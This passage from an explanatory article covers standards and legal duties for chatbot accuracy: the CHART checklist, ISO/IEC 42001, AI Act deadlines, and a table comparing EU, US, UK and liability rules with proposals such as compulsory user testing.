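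A checklist takes researchers a few hours to complete. But they can report everything and still have asked the wrong questions, and neither standard requires a control group or real users. Even so, an operator can fill in the CHART checklist for its own tests so that outsiders can judge them.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is separate from these standards. A certificate shows buyers that an organisation has procedures for identifying and handling risks, not that its chatbot gives correct answers. European standards bodies are writing more specific technical standards for the AI Act, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. The standards' late delivery was one of the Commission's main reasons for the postponement.

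### Duties and proposals compared

| Duty or proposal | Evidence required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Declared accuracy levels and consistent performance, for high-risk systems only | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and 2 August 2028 to products |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Instructions that let organisations interpret the output; an explanation of its role in a decision | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
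| AI Act, Article 50 | Users know that they are dealing with a machine | In force since August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate | In force; its application to invented statements is disputed |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision | In force; the Court of Justice explained the duty in 2025 |
| US device law | For patients' software, safety and effectiveness in proportion to risk; for exempt clinicians' software, a basis they can review | In force, but the FDA leaves general chatbots alone |
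| UK device law | Safety and performance for the medical purpose the maker claims | In force; general models without medical claims usually fall outside |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Reasonable care to avoid misleading statements | A Canadian tribunal applied it to a chatbot in 2024, without binding courts |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Records that can answer a claim that the software was unsafe | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
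| Duty to tell the truth | Design that puts truthfulness first, with disclosed limitations and confidence scores | Academic proposal |
| Compulsory user testing | Decisions by real users, compared with a control group | Researchers recommend it; the FDA is considering related tests |
| Independent evaluation | Results on private questions from an outside body | Under discussion |
| CHART and TRIPOD-LLM | A full account of the model, questions and scoring | Published in 2025; voluntary |
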